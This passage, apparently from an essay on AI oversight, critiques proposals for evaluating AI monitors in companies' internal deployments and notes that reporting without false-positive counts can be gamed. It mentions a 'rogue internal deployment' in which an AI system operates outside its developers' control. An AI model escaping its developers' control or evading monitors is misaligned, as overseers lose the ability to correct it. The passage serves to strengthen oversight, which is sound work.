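None of the five recommendations in GovAI's summary includes reporting false-positive counts. Without these counts, a company could send every transcript to human review and report that 100% of synthetic attacks reached reviewers. The share of attacks that reviewers escalate would reveal the problem only if they saw the attacks among the usual number of false alarms. They would probably do much better in a separate exercise with a short list of transcripts. False-positive counts should also be easier for companies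 to provide than most of what GovAI requests, since companies already investigate alarms and could record how many were false.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and check such figures. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) lists six claims for them to test. One is that monitors operate in all of a company's internal deployments, and another is that they would detect a rogue internal deployment, in which an AI system operates within the company but outside its developers' control. Evaluators would also examine whether the monitors can be trusted, which matters when a company builds them from its own models.

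In addition to staging attacks, evaluators inside a company could count the alarms from an ordinary week of work and draw their own random sample of the runs that raised no alarm.
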